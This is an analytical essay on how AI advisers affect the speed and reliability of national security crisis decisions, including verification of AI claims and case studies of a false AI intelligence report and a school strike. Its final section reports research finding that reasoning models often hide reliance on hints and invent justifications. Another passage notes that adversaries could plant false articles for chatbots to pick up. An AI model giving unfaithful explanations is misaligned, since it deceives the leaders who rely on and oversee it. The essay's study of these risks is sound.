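An advocate of AI could fairly object that AI can shorten some of the 14 hours too, since language models can also translate a foreign leader's speech, look up legal precedents or write the minutes of a meeting. If AI reduces 4 of those hours to 2, the total drops from 16 hours to 14. The formula allows for this, because p grows with every task that AI can help with. But p cannot reach Cukor's 97 percent as long as leaders spend hours arguing with each other and waiting for other governments.

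Nobody seems to have measured p for a real crisis, and it must vary a great deal. It was probably small in October 1962, when President Kennedy took a week to order a blockade of Cuba. Analysts had identified the Soviet missiles in aerial photographs before that week began. A faster search of the photographs might have brought the first meeting forward, but Kennedy and his advisers spent most of the next week arguing about what to do. In a crisis that brings hundreds of contradictory reports in its first hours, p would be much higher and an AI adviser would be more useful.

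### Steps that wait for other steps

In the invented example, every task waited for the previous one. In practice, many tasks overlap, so the length of the whole decision depends on the longest chain of tasks that have to follow one another, which project planners call the critical path. Speeding up a task off this path saves no time, because everyone still has to wait for the slower chain.

Suppose that, during the 10 hours of synthesis and drafting, American diplomats are also asking Japan and Australia whether they would support an escort mission. Their answers take 9 hours, and the Deputies Committee can't usefully meet until it has both the options and the answers. Without AI, the deputies wait 10 hours for the drafts. With AI, the drafts are ready after 2 hours, but the deputies still wait 9 hours for the answers. AI saves eight hours of synthesis and drafting, as in the earlier example,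 but the whole decision shortens by only one hour, from 24 to 23.

The order of the tasks can also make AI more useful. If the diplomats need a draft plan to show before they can ask their question, drafting is part of the longest chain of tasks, and each hour saved on it brings the allies' answers an hour sooner. A staff that wants to save time with an AI adviser would therefore use it first on whatever others are waiting for, which might mean writing a two-paragraph request to an ally before the full options paper.

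Some steps in a security crisis take the same time whatever software the staff use. A satellite has to pass over a harbor, an ambassador has to get an appointment, and a leader has to wait for the other side to answer a message. Meetings also add delays, since a paper finished at three in the morning may sit until the deputies meet at seven.

Even military targeting seems to have run into this limit. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a book on Project Maven that puts the program's capacity at 5,000 targets a day. In the Iran campaign, American forces struck an average of about 340 a day. If the book is right, Maven could propose targets far faster than those forces struck them, so speeding it up would have gained little. Aircraft, munitions and human approval may all have slowed the strikes, and by July the supply of worthwhile targets had become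 the limit.

### Where the saved hours go

An organization that saves time on a task may use it to do more work. In the Iran campaign, the time that Maven saved seems to have gone largely into striking more targets rather than into longer review. Feldstein told O'Connor that the time operators have to examine each package of intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. The strike on an Iranian girls' school came on the first day. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, warns in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* that as these tools become normal, militaries risk giving up human consideration for speed.

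Faster drafting could easily lead an NSC's staff to produce more paper. If AI cuts the time to draft a course of action from three hours to ten minutes, departments may send up eight of them instead of three, each with an annex. The principals, who are the busiest people in the process, then have to spend more time reading and comparing, which offsets part of the time the staff saved.

Leaders may also keep the original timetable and use the time saved to think. In the 24-hour example, the eight hours would allow a second meeting of the deputies, another round of questions to the intelligence agencies or some sleep. The president would still decide at hour 24, so anyone who measured only decision time would conclude that the AI adviser had made no difference. Whether leaders should use the time this way depends on the deadline and on what another meeting could still change.

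Or the timetable may shrink. A president who knows that options take minutes to draft may call the meeting for the same afternoon, and a rival government that moves faster may leave little choice. The schedule could then shrink by more time than AI has saved. Suppose the president wants to decide at hour 12. The process with the AI adviser takes 16 hours, of which drafting is only 2, so the staff would have to cut at least two of the extra four hours from work that AI does not speed up. They can't hurry the satellite or the Japanese cabinet, but they could cancel the Deputies Committee meeting, where members would have asked whether the draft was right.

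## Why might a fast adviser slow leaders down?

In June 2024, Chivvis and Kavanagh argued that an AI adviser could make a crisis decision take longer. They accepted that it could save analysts time, but their workshop on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan suggested that officials might spend that time, and perhaps more, weighing its advice.

### The Carnegie workshop

The two researchers were interested in the speed of decisions, how well leaders read an adversary, the balance of power between departments, and groupthink, a group's tendency to move towards agreement instead of testing its assumptions. As the crisis unfolded, they presented their technology and regional experts with the hypothetical assistant, which would suggest military options and describe their likely consequences.

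The experts immediately asked about the system underlying the assistant so that they could interpret its recommendations. They needed to understand the reasons for its advice before they could have much confidence in it, and knowing the probable consequences of each option was evidently not enough. They also wanted to weigh the assistant's advice against that of the human experts around the table.

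Chivvis and Kavanagh list several ways an AI adviser could slow a decision. AI systems sort data but also produce more of it, and officials have to weigh each new output, combine it with their other information and check whether it is authentic. They then need to understand why the system recommends what it does. The AI also becomes "just another voice in the process", and decisionmakers need to gain confidence in it.

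They add a fourth delay, uncertainty about how the adversary is using AI. Their example is a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president, which officials would have to assess while Congress and the public demanded a tougher response. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* also describes ignorance of a rival's algorithms as a danger, but predicts that it would make escalation more likely only after fighting has begun.

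The workshop supports some of these points better than others. The experts' questions are direct evidence that people want to know the reasons for a recommendation and to compare it with human advice. The point about the volume of material rests mostly on the authors' own reasoning. They also say only that the adversary's AI would "probably" get in the way of quick decisions.

This was also a single workshop about a system that did not exist. The article doesn't give the number of participants or say how long their discussions took, and no second group worked through the same crisis without the assistant. So nobody can tell whether the questions would have taken minutes or hours, or whether the experts would have questioned an unfamiliar human planner just as hard. Some participants were technology experts, who are perhaps the most likely to ask how a system works. The participants were also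 meeting this system for the first time in the middle of a crisis, whereas a sensible government would have introduced it months earlier.

### Extra work or replaced work

The argument holds if AI output adds to officials' workload, but it can fail if the output replaces some of their existing work.

Suppose the Pentagon's staff need three hours to write an options paper on a blockade and the deputies need an hour to discuss it, so they finish after four hours. If an AI adviser also writes a paper in ten minutes, and the deputies spend an extra 40 minutes discussing it, they finish after 4 hours and 40 minutes. But if the staff spend an hour correcting that same AI paper instead of writing their own, and the deputies spend an hour discussing only the corrected version, they finish after 2 hours and 10 minutes.

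Under the second arrangement, if the staff corrected the draft within 2 hours and 50 minutes, the deputies would finish no later than they would have without AI. An extra paper doesn't always delay the deputies by its full reading time, because they can read it while they wait for the staff's paper.

Staff may still have to do some of the replaced work later, though. An officer who has written a paper from the raw reports knows which of them are weak and can answer a deputy's question on the spot, while one who has spent an hour correcting an AI draft may have to look up the answer. If that happens often enough during the meeting, the delays for the deputies will offset part of the time that the staff saved.

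The Carnegie assistant was used in the meeting itself, where it was most likely to add work, because all the human experts were still there and its advice was one more thing to discuss. Jensen and Macias's proposal to use a language model in the NSC's staff work would be more likely to save time, because the model would write summaries and questions that people now write by hand. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, also expect that AI might displace some of the people in the decisionmaking chain while leaders keep the final say on the use of force.

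The cuts to the NSC since 2025 probably make AI papers more likely to replace staff papers. A council with a few dozen policy experts writes fewer papers to compete with AI papers and has fewer people who can check them.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that human bottlenecks may limit how much AI speeds up strategic decisions on cyberattacks, which is a milder claim than Chivvis and Kavanagh's. A bottleneck reduces the time saved, but the decision takes longer than before only if the AI also creates new work.

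### Sixteen British officials

The closest parallel to the Carnegie workshop was an exercise held in Britain in January 2024, described in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024). Sixteen senior officials from several government departments and agencies worked through a scenario about election security. They received intelligence assessments supposedly based on a machine-learning classifier, a program that sorts data into categories. The researchers had made up the classifier's outputs but kept the system technically plausible.

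The officials examined the AI-based findings much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model whose workings nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from sources they could understand. They were more willing to believe that AI had detected an event than that it had identified the cause. An AI finding could prompt them to investigate, but it was not enough on its own for high-stakes action.

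This supports the Carnegie argument, except that only a minority of the British officials asked for technical details, such as how the developers had trained the model or how it had performed in the past. Most seem to have wanted a second source, as they would for a report from a human spy. If senior leaders behave like these officials, corroboration could delay them more than questions about the software. Hughes and colleagues warn that corroborating AI output by hand could reduce the time the AI saves.

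The researchers did not time this, however, and they compared the officials' scrutiny with usual practice rather than with a second group that received the same findings from human analysts. They also acknowledge that people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching, and senior officials have good reason to look careful.

The same report also contains evidence that AI may not slow leaders down. It cites an American estimate that AI could save an intelligence analyst more than 45 days a year on tasks such as transcription and research. AI would be replacing work that a leader need never see. Hughes and colleagues want the government to accredit AI systems before they are needed, and they want analysts to allow for a system's error rate when they state their confidence in an assessment. A minister would then receive one assessment with one confidence rating, as now, and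 much of the questioning would already have happened. The report also suggests short, optional briefings on the AI just before high-stakes meetings, which would add back a little of the delay.

### When nobody asks

The Carnegie argument depends on leaders questioning the AI, but Erskine and Miller expect many to accept its advice too readily. They argue that people mistake a language model's fluent text for reasoned judgment. This strengthens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and may tempt leaders to hand over responsibility for decisions about war. Leaders would then accept the advice quickly, including any mistakes. Their article introduces a collection of research and does not test how leaders behave. However, President Trump reportedly came away from his session with Grok thinking it "ingenious", which fits their description better than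 it fits the Carnegie experts' caution.

Chivvis and Kavanagh recognized this danger themselves. One of their experts compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, there. An intelligence analyst might well hesitate to contradict either.

Trusting an AI adviser can also slow leaders down. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame, a simulated crisis in which people make the decisions, held at the US Army War College in July 2025. One team had Donovan, a system from the company Scale AI that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network. The organizers discouraged the team from using Donovan at first, but the players asked it for a plan as soon as they were allowed to. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The players realized this thirty minutes into the game, but one of them still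 objected, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to make the changes it needed and nearly lost.

Here the delay came from too little checking at the start, a cause Chivvis and Kavanagh don't list. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026. The players were also planning a military operation, so the game is only a rough guide to what a cabinet would do.

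An exercise earlier that month came closer to the NSC's work. Army strategists in training had to draft American policy after a Chinese cyberattack, and their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's initial recommendation. Wilcox and Metcalf don't report how long the students took to move away from that recommendation.

Officers' trust in an AI system seems to depend a good deal on what they know about it. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read several descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied features such as the technology's precision, purpose and degree of human control, then asked officers how much they trusted it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for moderate precision to 0.70 for the highest. The officers also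 trusted AI more when humans kept some control over it and when international rules governed its use.

Agencies can establish most of these things before a crisis, which should leave leaders with fewer questions during one. But the survey is weak evidence about advice to a president, because it described a technology that Army forces use in war. Lushenko also did not measure how long anyone took to decide. He notes that users can be so skeptical of a system that they keep intervening and lose its benefit.

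Training may help with the opposite fault of relying too much on AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared students at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that the students had better calibrated views of AI and were less prone to automation bias. The two groups differ in many ways besides training, so the comparison can't show how much training contributed. But the finding fits Chivvis and Kavanagh's view that leaders' training and experience with a system could decide whether it helps them.

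### What has changed since 2024

Models like the hypothetical assistant of 2024 now exist. A current model can draft courses of action, cite the reports it used and revise an option within minutes when an ally refuses to take part. It can also answer many of the questions the Carnegie experts asked, although its answers about its own reasoning also need checking.

Officials are also much more familiar with such systems. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the launch of GenAI.mil, part of the Pentagon's rapid expansion of AI among its personnel. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports plans to put commercial models such as Grok on classified and unclassified defense networks. Hughes and colleagues predicted that leaders would ask for less assurance as AI became part of daily life, and basic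 questions about what the system is probably already cause less delay than they once did.

However, an official who has used a chatbot every day for a year knows how well it summarizes meetings, but not how often it is right about a blockade. The government may not know much more than the official does. Between April and July, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners, most of whom had worked for the US government. Several complained that decisionmakers cannot "independently verify the behaviors of AI systems" before using them for critical tasks.

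The problem of volume has become worse. Claude wrote its 2,000-word Iran memo in four minutes. At that speed, an AI adviser could write 15 such memos in an hour, and a president would need two hours to read them. Better models won't make the president read faster, though a disciplined staff could ask for only one memo.

The practitioners in the survey worried about both slow responses and fast decisions. Fifty-nine percent named the speed of response among the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, and 62 percent ranked faster decision cycles "beyond human command" among the top three military risks of AI. But that ranking was about operational decisions, where AI can replace much of the work between spotting a target and striking it, while Chivvis and Kavanagh were writing about leaders who still have to agree on an aim. If both groups are right, a president could find the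 military ready to act long before the NSC has finished questioning its AI adviser.

AI could also give leaders more time by warning them earlier, even if they decide no faster. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) raises the possibility that AI in early warning and surveillance could extend the time available for a decision in a nuclear crisis. In the Taiwan case, if AI detected the Chinese ships massing two days earlier and the deadline stayed the same, officials could spend several hours questioning an AI adviser and still have more time left than they would have had without the earlier warning.

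Nobody seems to have published a timed version of the Carnegie workshop, which would now be fairly easy to run with a real system. Some groups of officials would face the blockade without AI, some would receive an AI paper as well as the staff's, and others would receive a staff paper that began as an AI draft. The researchers would need several groups for each arrangement, because one talkative participant can easily add more time than the AI saves.

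## How long does it take to check what an AI adviser says?

Finding out whether a claim is true can take a minute or several days. The time depends largely on the claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and what people or software did to it on the way. An official who gets an AI-written sentence along with the intercepted message behind it can check the sentence by reading the message. Without that record, someone first has to notice something unusual that needs checking. In the spring of 2026, American officials noticed only after military aircraft were in the air.

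### The Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, American forces planned to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after receiving an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported on CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the report was wrong and that an AI chatbot had produced the error.

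Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii provided intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. According to CNN's account, relayed in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* (Menon, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command then asked a chatbot about this intelligence. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications, and wrongly concluded that the cargo was for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which went out through military channels.

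Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN on how far the preparations went. Two sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of them and a third source said that planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials "dug deeper" into the report, found that AI had helped write it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding.

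The whole account depends on four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN, and the other outlets that carried the story repeated CNN's reporting. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but the second claim is one person's view of how China would have reacted. It is also unclear how high the report went, and nothing published suggests that the president or the NSC discussed it. The case is therefore evidence about how a false claim travels towards senior leaders, not about how they handle one.

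The government has added very little. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to Agence France-Presse. Within days, the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the senators relied on public reports and released no independent evidence. No inspector general seems to have published findings on the ship.

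### Why the check came so late

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) describes the report's format as one that military decisionmakers are used to treating as reliable. That habit was reasonable when only people wrote such reports, because a finished report was a sign that an analyst had spent hours with the sources. A chatbot can now produce the same headings and careful tone in seconds, whether or not anyone has looked at the sources.

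The chatbot's claim that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components was also believable. In late 2025, an American special operations team took Chinese-made components from a ship off Sri Lanka, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran* (2025). By the following spring, ship boardings were a familiar part of the war. The cover of the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) shows Marines boarding an Iranian-flagged tanker on 20 May, during the American blockade. A commander who read the chatbot's claim had little reason to find it odd, whereas an obviously implausible cargo would have led someone to check the manifest that morning.

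The check was much more disruptive because it started late. Suppose, using invented figures, that preparing a boarding takes six hours and checking the cargo takes two. If officials start both at once, the check adds no time, because it finishes before the crews are ready. If they start checking at hour six, they delay the boarding by two hours. If the ship will reach port at hour seven, they no longer have time to finish the check, so they must board on an unchecked claim or let the ship go. If the report had noted that a chatbot identified the cargo, its first reader could have started the check at hour zero.

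CNN's sources warned that analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster might accept AI conclusions without enough verification, and said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, made much the same point to Feng (2026) in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, though the article appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, which has its own reasons to emphasize American mistakes. The Pentagon stated in its January strategy that moving too slowly is now a bigger risk than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

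An analyst without a chatbot could also have misread the manifest, but would probably remember which line had suggested nuclear components, and a colleague could ask about it over the phone. An analyst who took the conclusion from a chatbot may not know which line it was.

The coverage of the ship contains a harmless error of the same kind. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with finding the mistake, but according to CNN, the analyst wrote the report and other officials found the mistake. Any reader can check this against CNN's text in a minute.

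### What a check involves

The simplest part of a check is tracing the claim to its source. For the ship, that meant comparing the report with the manifest. An intelligence claim may have passed through an intercept, a translation and a summary before it reaches an AI adviser, and a mistake at any stage will carry through to the final paper. Tracing takes minutes if each stage is on record. If not, someone has to search for the original, which may be in another agency's files that the person checking has no clearance to open.

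The next step is to check whether the sources are independent. Suppose an AI adviser reports that an intercept and a newspaper article both describe a Chinese plan to seize a Taiwanese island. If an official leaked the intercept to the newspaper, the article does not corroborate it. The British officials in the 2024 exercise wanted corroboration for AI findings, but it is hard to tell whether they have any when an AI summary blends its sources. The chatbot in the ship case had blended public and secret material in this way.

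Checking some claims also requires a person who knows the subject. The cargo taken off Sri Lanka reportedly included gyroscopes and spectrometers, which have both civilian and military uses. An official could read such a manifest correctly and still not know what the parts were for. An engineer might answer in five minutes, but most of the time this step takes is spent waiting for the engineer, who may work for another department, be asleep, or lack the clearance to see the question.

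None of this works for predictions, such as how China would respond to a naval escort. Leaders can only ask what the prediction is based on and whether people who know the Chinese government find it convincing. Checking time therefore applies only to the factual parts of an options paper, and a paper with no factual errors can still recommend a terrible course of action.

### Forty claims and one checker

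An invented example shows how quickly checking can use up the time that AI saves. An AI adviser writes a paper on the Taiwan blockade that contains 40 factual claims. Each has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 45 percent. So the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

If an AI adviser gets 98 percent of its claims right, a paper with 40 claims will contain at least one mistake more often than not. If each claim takes 15 minutes to check, one person needs 10 hours to check them all.

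But many of the 40 claims hardly matter. The wrong tonnage for a Chinese frigate, for example, wouldn't change the president's choice. Suppose the decision depends on five claims, such as whether Chinese ships have orders to fire and whether Japan will open its ports. Checking those takes 75 minutes. Without a check, the chance that at least one of the five is wrong is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent. If the check catches nine errors in ten, the risk falls to about 1 percent. The other 35 claims still have a 51 percent chance of containing an error, which leaders accept because they don't expect such an error to change the decision.

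The result depends heavily on the error rate, which nobody knows for a new crisis.

| Chance that each claim is wrong | At least one error in 40 claims | At least one error in the five that matter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 18% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 33% | 5% |
| 2% | 55% | 10% |
| 5% | 87% | 23% |

In the earlier invented example of a 24-hour decision, drafting five times faster saved 8 hours. If one person then checked all 40 claims while everyone else waited, the decision would take 26 hours, longer than without AI. Two people could finish the checks in 5 hours, which would leave a saving of 3 hours. If one person checked only the five important claims, the decision would take 17 hours and 15 minutes. Five people could check those claims in 15 minutes, if that many suitable staff were available.

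This overstates the burden in one respect. Papers written by people also contain errors, and careful officials already check them, so only the extra checking should be attributed to the AI adviser.

The assumption that errors are independent is less safe, because real mistakes tend to come in groups. Suppose the 40 claims come from eight documents, five from each, and the AI adviser has a 2 percent chance of misreading any one document so badly that all five claims from it are wrong. The chance of an error somewhere in the paper drops to 15 percent, but each error comes with four others, and the five false claims will seem to support one another. After misreading one line, the adviser may report that a ship carries nuclear components, then discuss who ordered them, where they are going and why the crew has hidden them. Staff who suspect this kind of error should check the eight documents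 before the 40 claims. At 15 minutes per document, this would take one person two hours.

Choosing the five claims also takes judgment. A useful test is whether the recommendation would change if the claim were false. For the boarding, the nature of the cargo is an obvious choice. The test is harder to apply to a paper with several options, because a claim that seems like background to the Treasury may be vital to the Pentagon, and time spent arguing over the list counts as checking time.

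### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran, killing an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a Los Angeles Times report on what investigators found. The American military had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool wasn't connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders.

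Although the correct information existed and staff reviewed the building several times over the following years, nobody updated the database. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. A second review that only compares a record with the same old imagery is no more likely to find the mistake than the first.

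AI's part in the strike has not been established. Claude, inside the Maven system, reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but no published evidence shows whether it suggested the school. In their letter, the three senators cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated data. In the Los Angeles Times account, the failures lay with the databases and the people who maintained them, and could have caused the same strike without any AI. Both accounts could be true, because an AI system that draws on an outdated database will pass on any errors in it, and will do so faster than people would.

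It is also unclear whether anyone vetted the target, an optional step that tests the intelligence behind it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. If commanders skipped vetting because the target list was so long, AI would be partly the cause, since it lengthened the list. The Pentagon could probably settle much of this. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. It had not released the results by July, when lawmakers demanded them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe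 of Iran school strike*).

The lesson about records also applies to advice for a president, because an AI adviser asked for options on Iran would read many of the same databases. An official who traced its claim about Minab to the official record would have found the same claim there.

### Fake videos and voices

Leaders also have to check material made to deceive them. The Carnegie workshop's example was a deepfake, a realistic AI-made imitation of a person, that showed Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Such a video comes with no honest record of its origin. Technicians can look for signs of manipulation in the file, but reaching the person shown is often a more convincing check. That could take hours during a blockade with communications down.

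In June 2025, someone used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style. According to a State Department cable that The Washington Post reported in July, the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed. Anyone who doubted such a message could call the State Department on a known number, which takes a few minutes on an ordinary day. If the message had announced an attack, those minutes would have mattered more, and the department's lines might have been busy.

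Fakes also make genuine material slower to use. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned in August 2026 that people with simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). If officials receive 20 videos from Taiwan and expect one to be fake, they have to check all 20, or at least every one that might change the decision. A single good fake made in an afternoon can therefore add many hours to a government's checking, even if nobody believes it.

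Bradley was describing deception by others, but the false report on the ship came from an analyst at his own command. The two problems can also combine, because the chatbot in that case drew partly on public information, which anybody can publish. A hostile government that expects American analysts to use chatbots could plant false articles for the chatbots to find. A chatbot might then repeat the falsehood in a neat summary alongside genuine secret intelligence, with no grainy video to make a reader suspicious. Nobody has reported that this happened with the ship.

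### What could make checking faster

Most of the proposed remedies are meant to keep a record of where information came from or to automate part of the check. There is little evidence on how much time any of them would save a government in a crisis.

Source links are the most straightforward way to speed up checking. If an AI adviser attaches the relevant passage to every claim, the person checking no longer has to look for it. If, in the example of 40 claims, 10 of the 15 minutes per claim are spent searching and 5 reading, links would cut the full check from 10 hours to 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the check of the five important claims from 75 minutes to 25. The satellite search for Chinese missile sites gives some support for this, because the computer took people directly to each candidate. But an intercepted conversation takes longer to judge than a picture of a missile site. Links also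 help only if someone opens them, and a busy official may not, because a page full of references already looks well checked.

Labeling AI-written text would take almost no time, and a label on the ship report might have prompted the check hours earlier. However, President Biden's rule requiring a warning on analysis based solely on AI output was probably still in force when the report circulated. The analyst may not have known the rule, or may have thought it did not cover a report with some human input. The officials who prepared the boarding evidently did not know AI was involved.

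Labels will also become less informative as AI use spreads, because readers will stop noticing the words "prepared with AI" once nearly every document carries them. A more useful label would state what the AI did. In the ship case, using AI to identify the cargo caused the error, while using it later to format the report did no harm to the facts. If the report had been labeled "A chatbot identified the cargo and no specialist has confirmed it", a commander would have known what to check.

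Common verification standards could save time for readers in other parts of government, who would know what the author had already checked and wouldn't have to repeat it. For now, readers can't assume much about what has been checked. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays CNN's finding that military and intelligence organizations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. The Pentagon's principles call for AI to be traceable and reliable, but they don't specify when one source is enough. Trump ordered standard testing methods by October, but these are for AI systems, and a system that passes can still be wrong about a particular ship.

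Someone would also have to write the standards and make sure people followed them. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026, according to an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

The senators' own proposal, that no intelligence product sent to readers should contain AI-generated errors, is too strict. For a paper with 40 claims to have even a 99 percent chance of meeting that standard, the error rate for each claim would have to be about 1 in 4,000. Human analysts surely don't achieve that either. An agency that took the rule literally would check every sentence of every paper, and in a fast crisis its intelligence would arrive after the deadline. Requiring a second person to check any claim that could trigger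 military action would have covered the ship case with a small fraction of the checking.

A second AI model could also compare all 40 claims with their sources in minutes. If it caught 80 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the correct claims, the chance that the paper still contains an error would fall from 55 percent to about 15 percent. On average, people would have to check two or three flagged claims, which would take around 40 minutes, instead of spending 10 hours checking all 40. On these invented figures, no other remedy saves as much time.

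That estimate depends heavily on the second model catching 80 percent of the errors, though. Two models trained on similar text and given the same misleading article about the ship may well make the same mistake. If the second model caught only 20 percent of the errors, the chance of an error in the paper would still be 48 percent, and officials might trust the paper more because it had passed a check. A second system is more useful if it consults a source the first did not. After the strike in Minab, some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare the military's target records with public services such as Google Maps and flag any mismatch for a person to review. The comparison would take seconds per building, and it could have caught the error in Minab if the public map showed a school there.

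## Do leaders need to understand the AI's reasoning before they use its advice?

When an AI adviser forecasts how Beijing would respond to a naval escort, staff have no source to check the forecast against. It is natural to ask for the AI's reasons, as the experts in the Carnegie workshop immediately did. The time needed to answer depends on what the leader wants to know.

### Workings, reasons and record

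A leader may want to know how the system works, why it gave this answer, or how often it has been right on similar questions. The times below are rough estimates.

| Question | What a useful answer contains | Time it takes in a crisis | Can staff prepare it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does it work? | The kind of model, the data it can search, where it tends to fail | A ten-minute briefing | Yes, all of it |
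| Why this answer? | The facts and assumptions that decided the recommendation | Seconds for the AI to write reasons, minutes or hours for staff to test them | Only the method of testing |
| How often has it been right? | Results on similar questions, including the failures | A minute to read | Yes, but collecting the results takes months or years |

A president can use an AI's advice without knowing most of how the system works. Presidents have long relied on satellite photographs without knowing how the cameras work, because specialists have tested the cameras. Hughes and colleagues recommend a similar division of labor for AI in British intelligence. Analysts would evaluate the system, and ministers would get a plain-language assessment, with technical details available on request.

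The system's track record is the most direct evidence of whether to believe it. But a leader who asks for that record three hours into a crisis can get only what someone has already collected.

Reading an AI adviser's reasons for a specific answer always takes time during the crisis, because they can't exist before the advice does, but it can be well worth the time. If the AI recommends escorts on the grounds that Japan will open its ports, and the president has just heard from Tokyo that it won't, the president can see that the advice has lost its basis without knowing anything about AI. A leader can judge a reason used this way as an argument, on its merits, whoever or whatever wrote it. Treating the reasons as a description of what produced the answer is much riskier.

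### Why the stated reasons may not be the real ones

Nobody can tell why a language model made a recommendation just by reading its internal numbers. When an official asks why it recommended escorts, the model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not match the calculation that produced the recommendation.

Newer "reasoning models" write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This helps leaders understand the answer, which depends partly on the working. But the model also draws directly on the original question, and sometimes the working has little effect on the answer.

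Researchers call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition quoted in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). An explanation can be unfaithful because it includes reasons that didn't affect the prediction or leaves out something that did.

In one common test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint at one of the answers, such as a remark that the user favors it. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20 percent of the time. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) adds that models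 often invented a derivation to support the hinted answer.

Other findings are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models that do not write out their working first, though the test used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that the working tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, but also evidence of "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after its answer is fixed.

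Researchers can also cut a model's written reasoning short, insert a mistake or replace it with meaningless filler, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues ran these tests on Claude models in 2023, and specialists still summarize the results in opposite ways. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that larger models were generally more faithful, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that larger models may be less so. NSC staff are therefore unlikely to get a firm figure for how faithful the model on their own network is.

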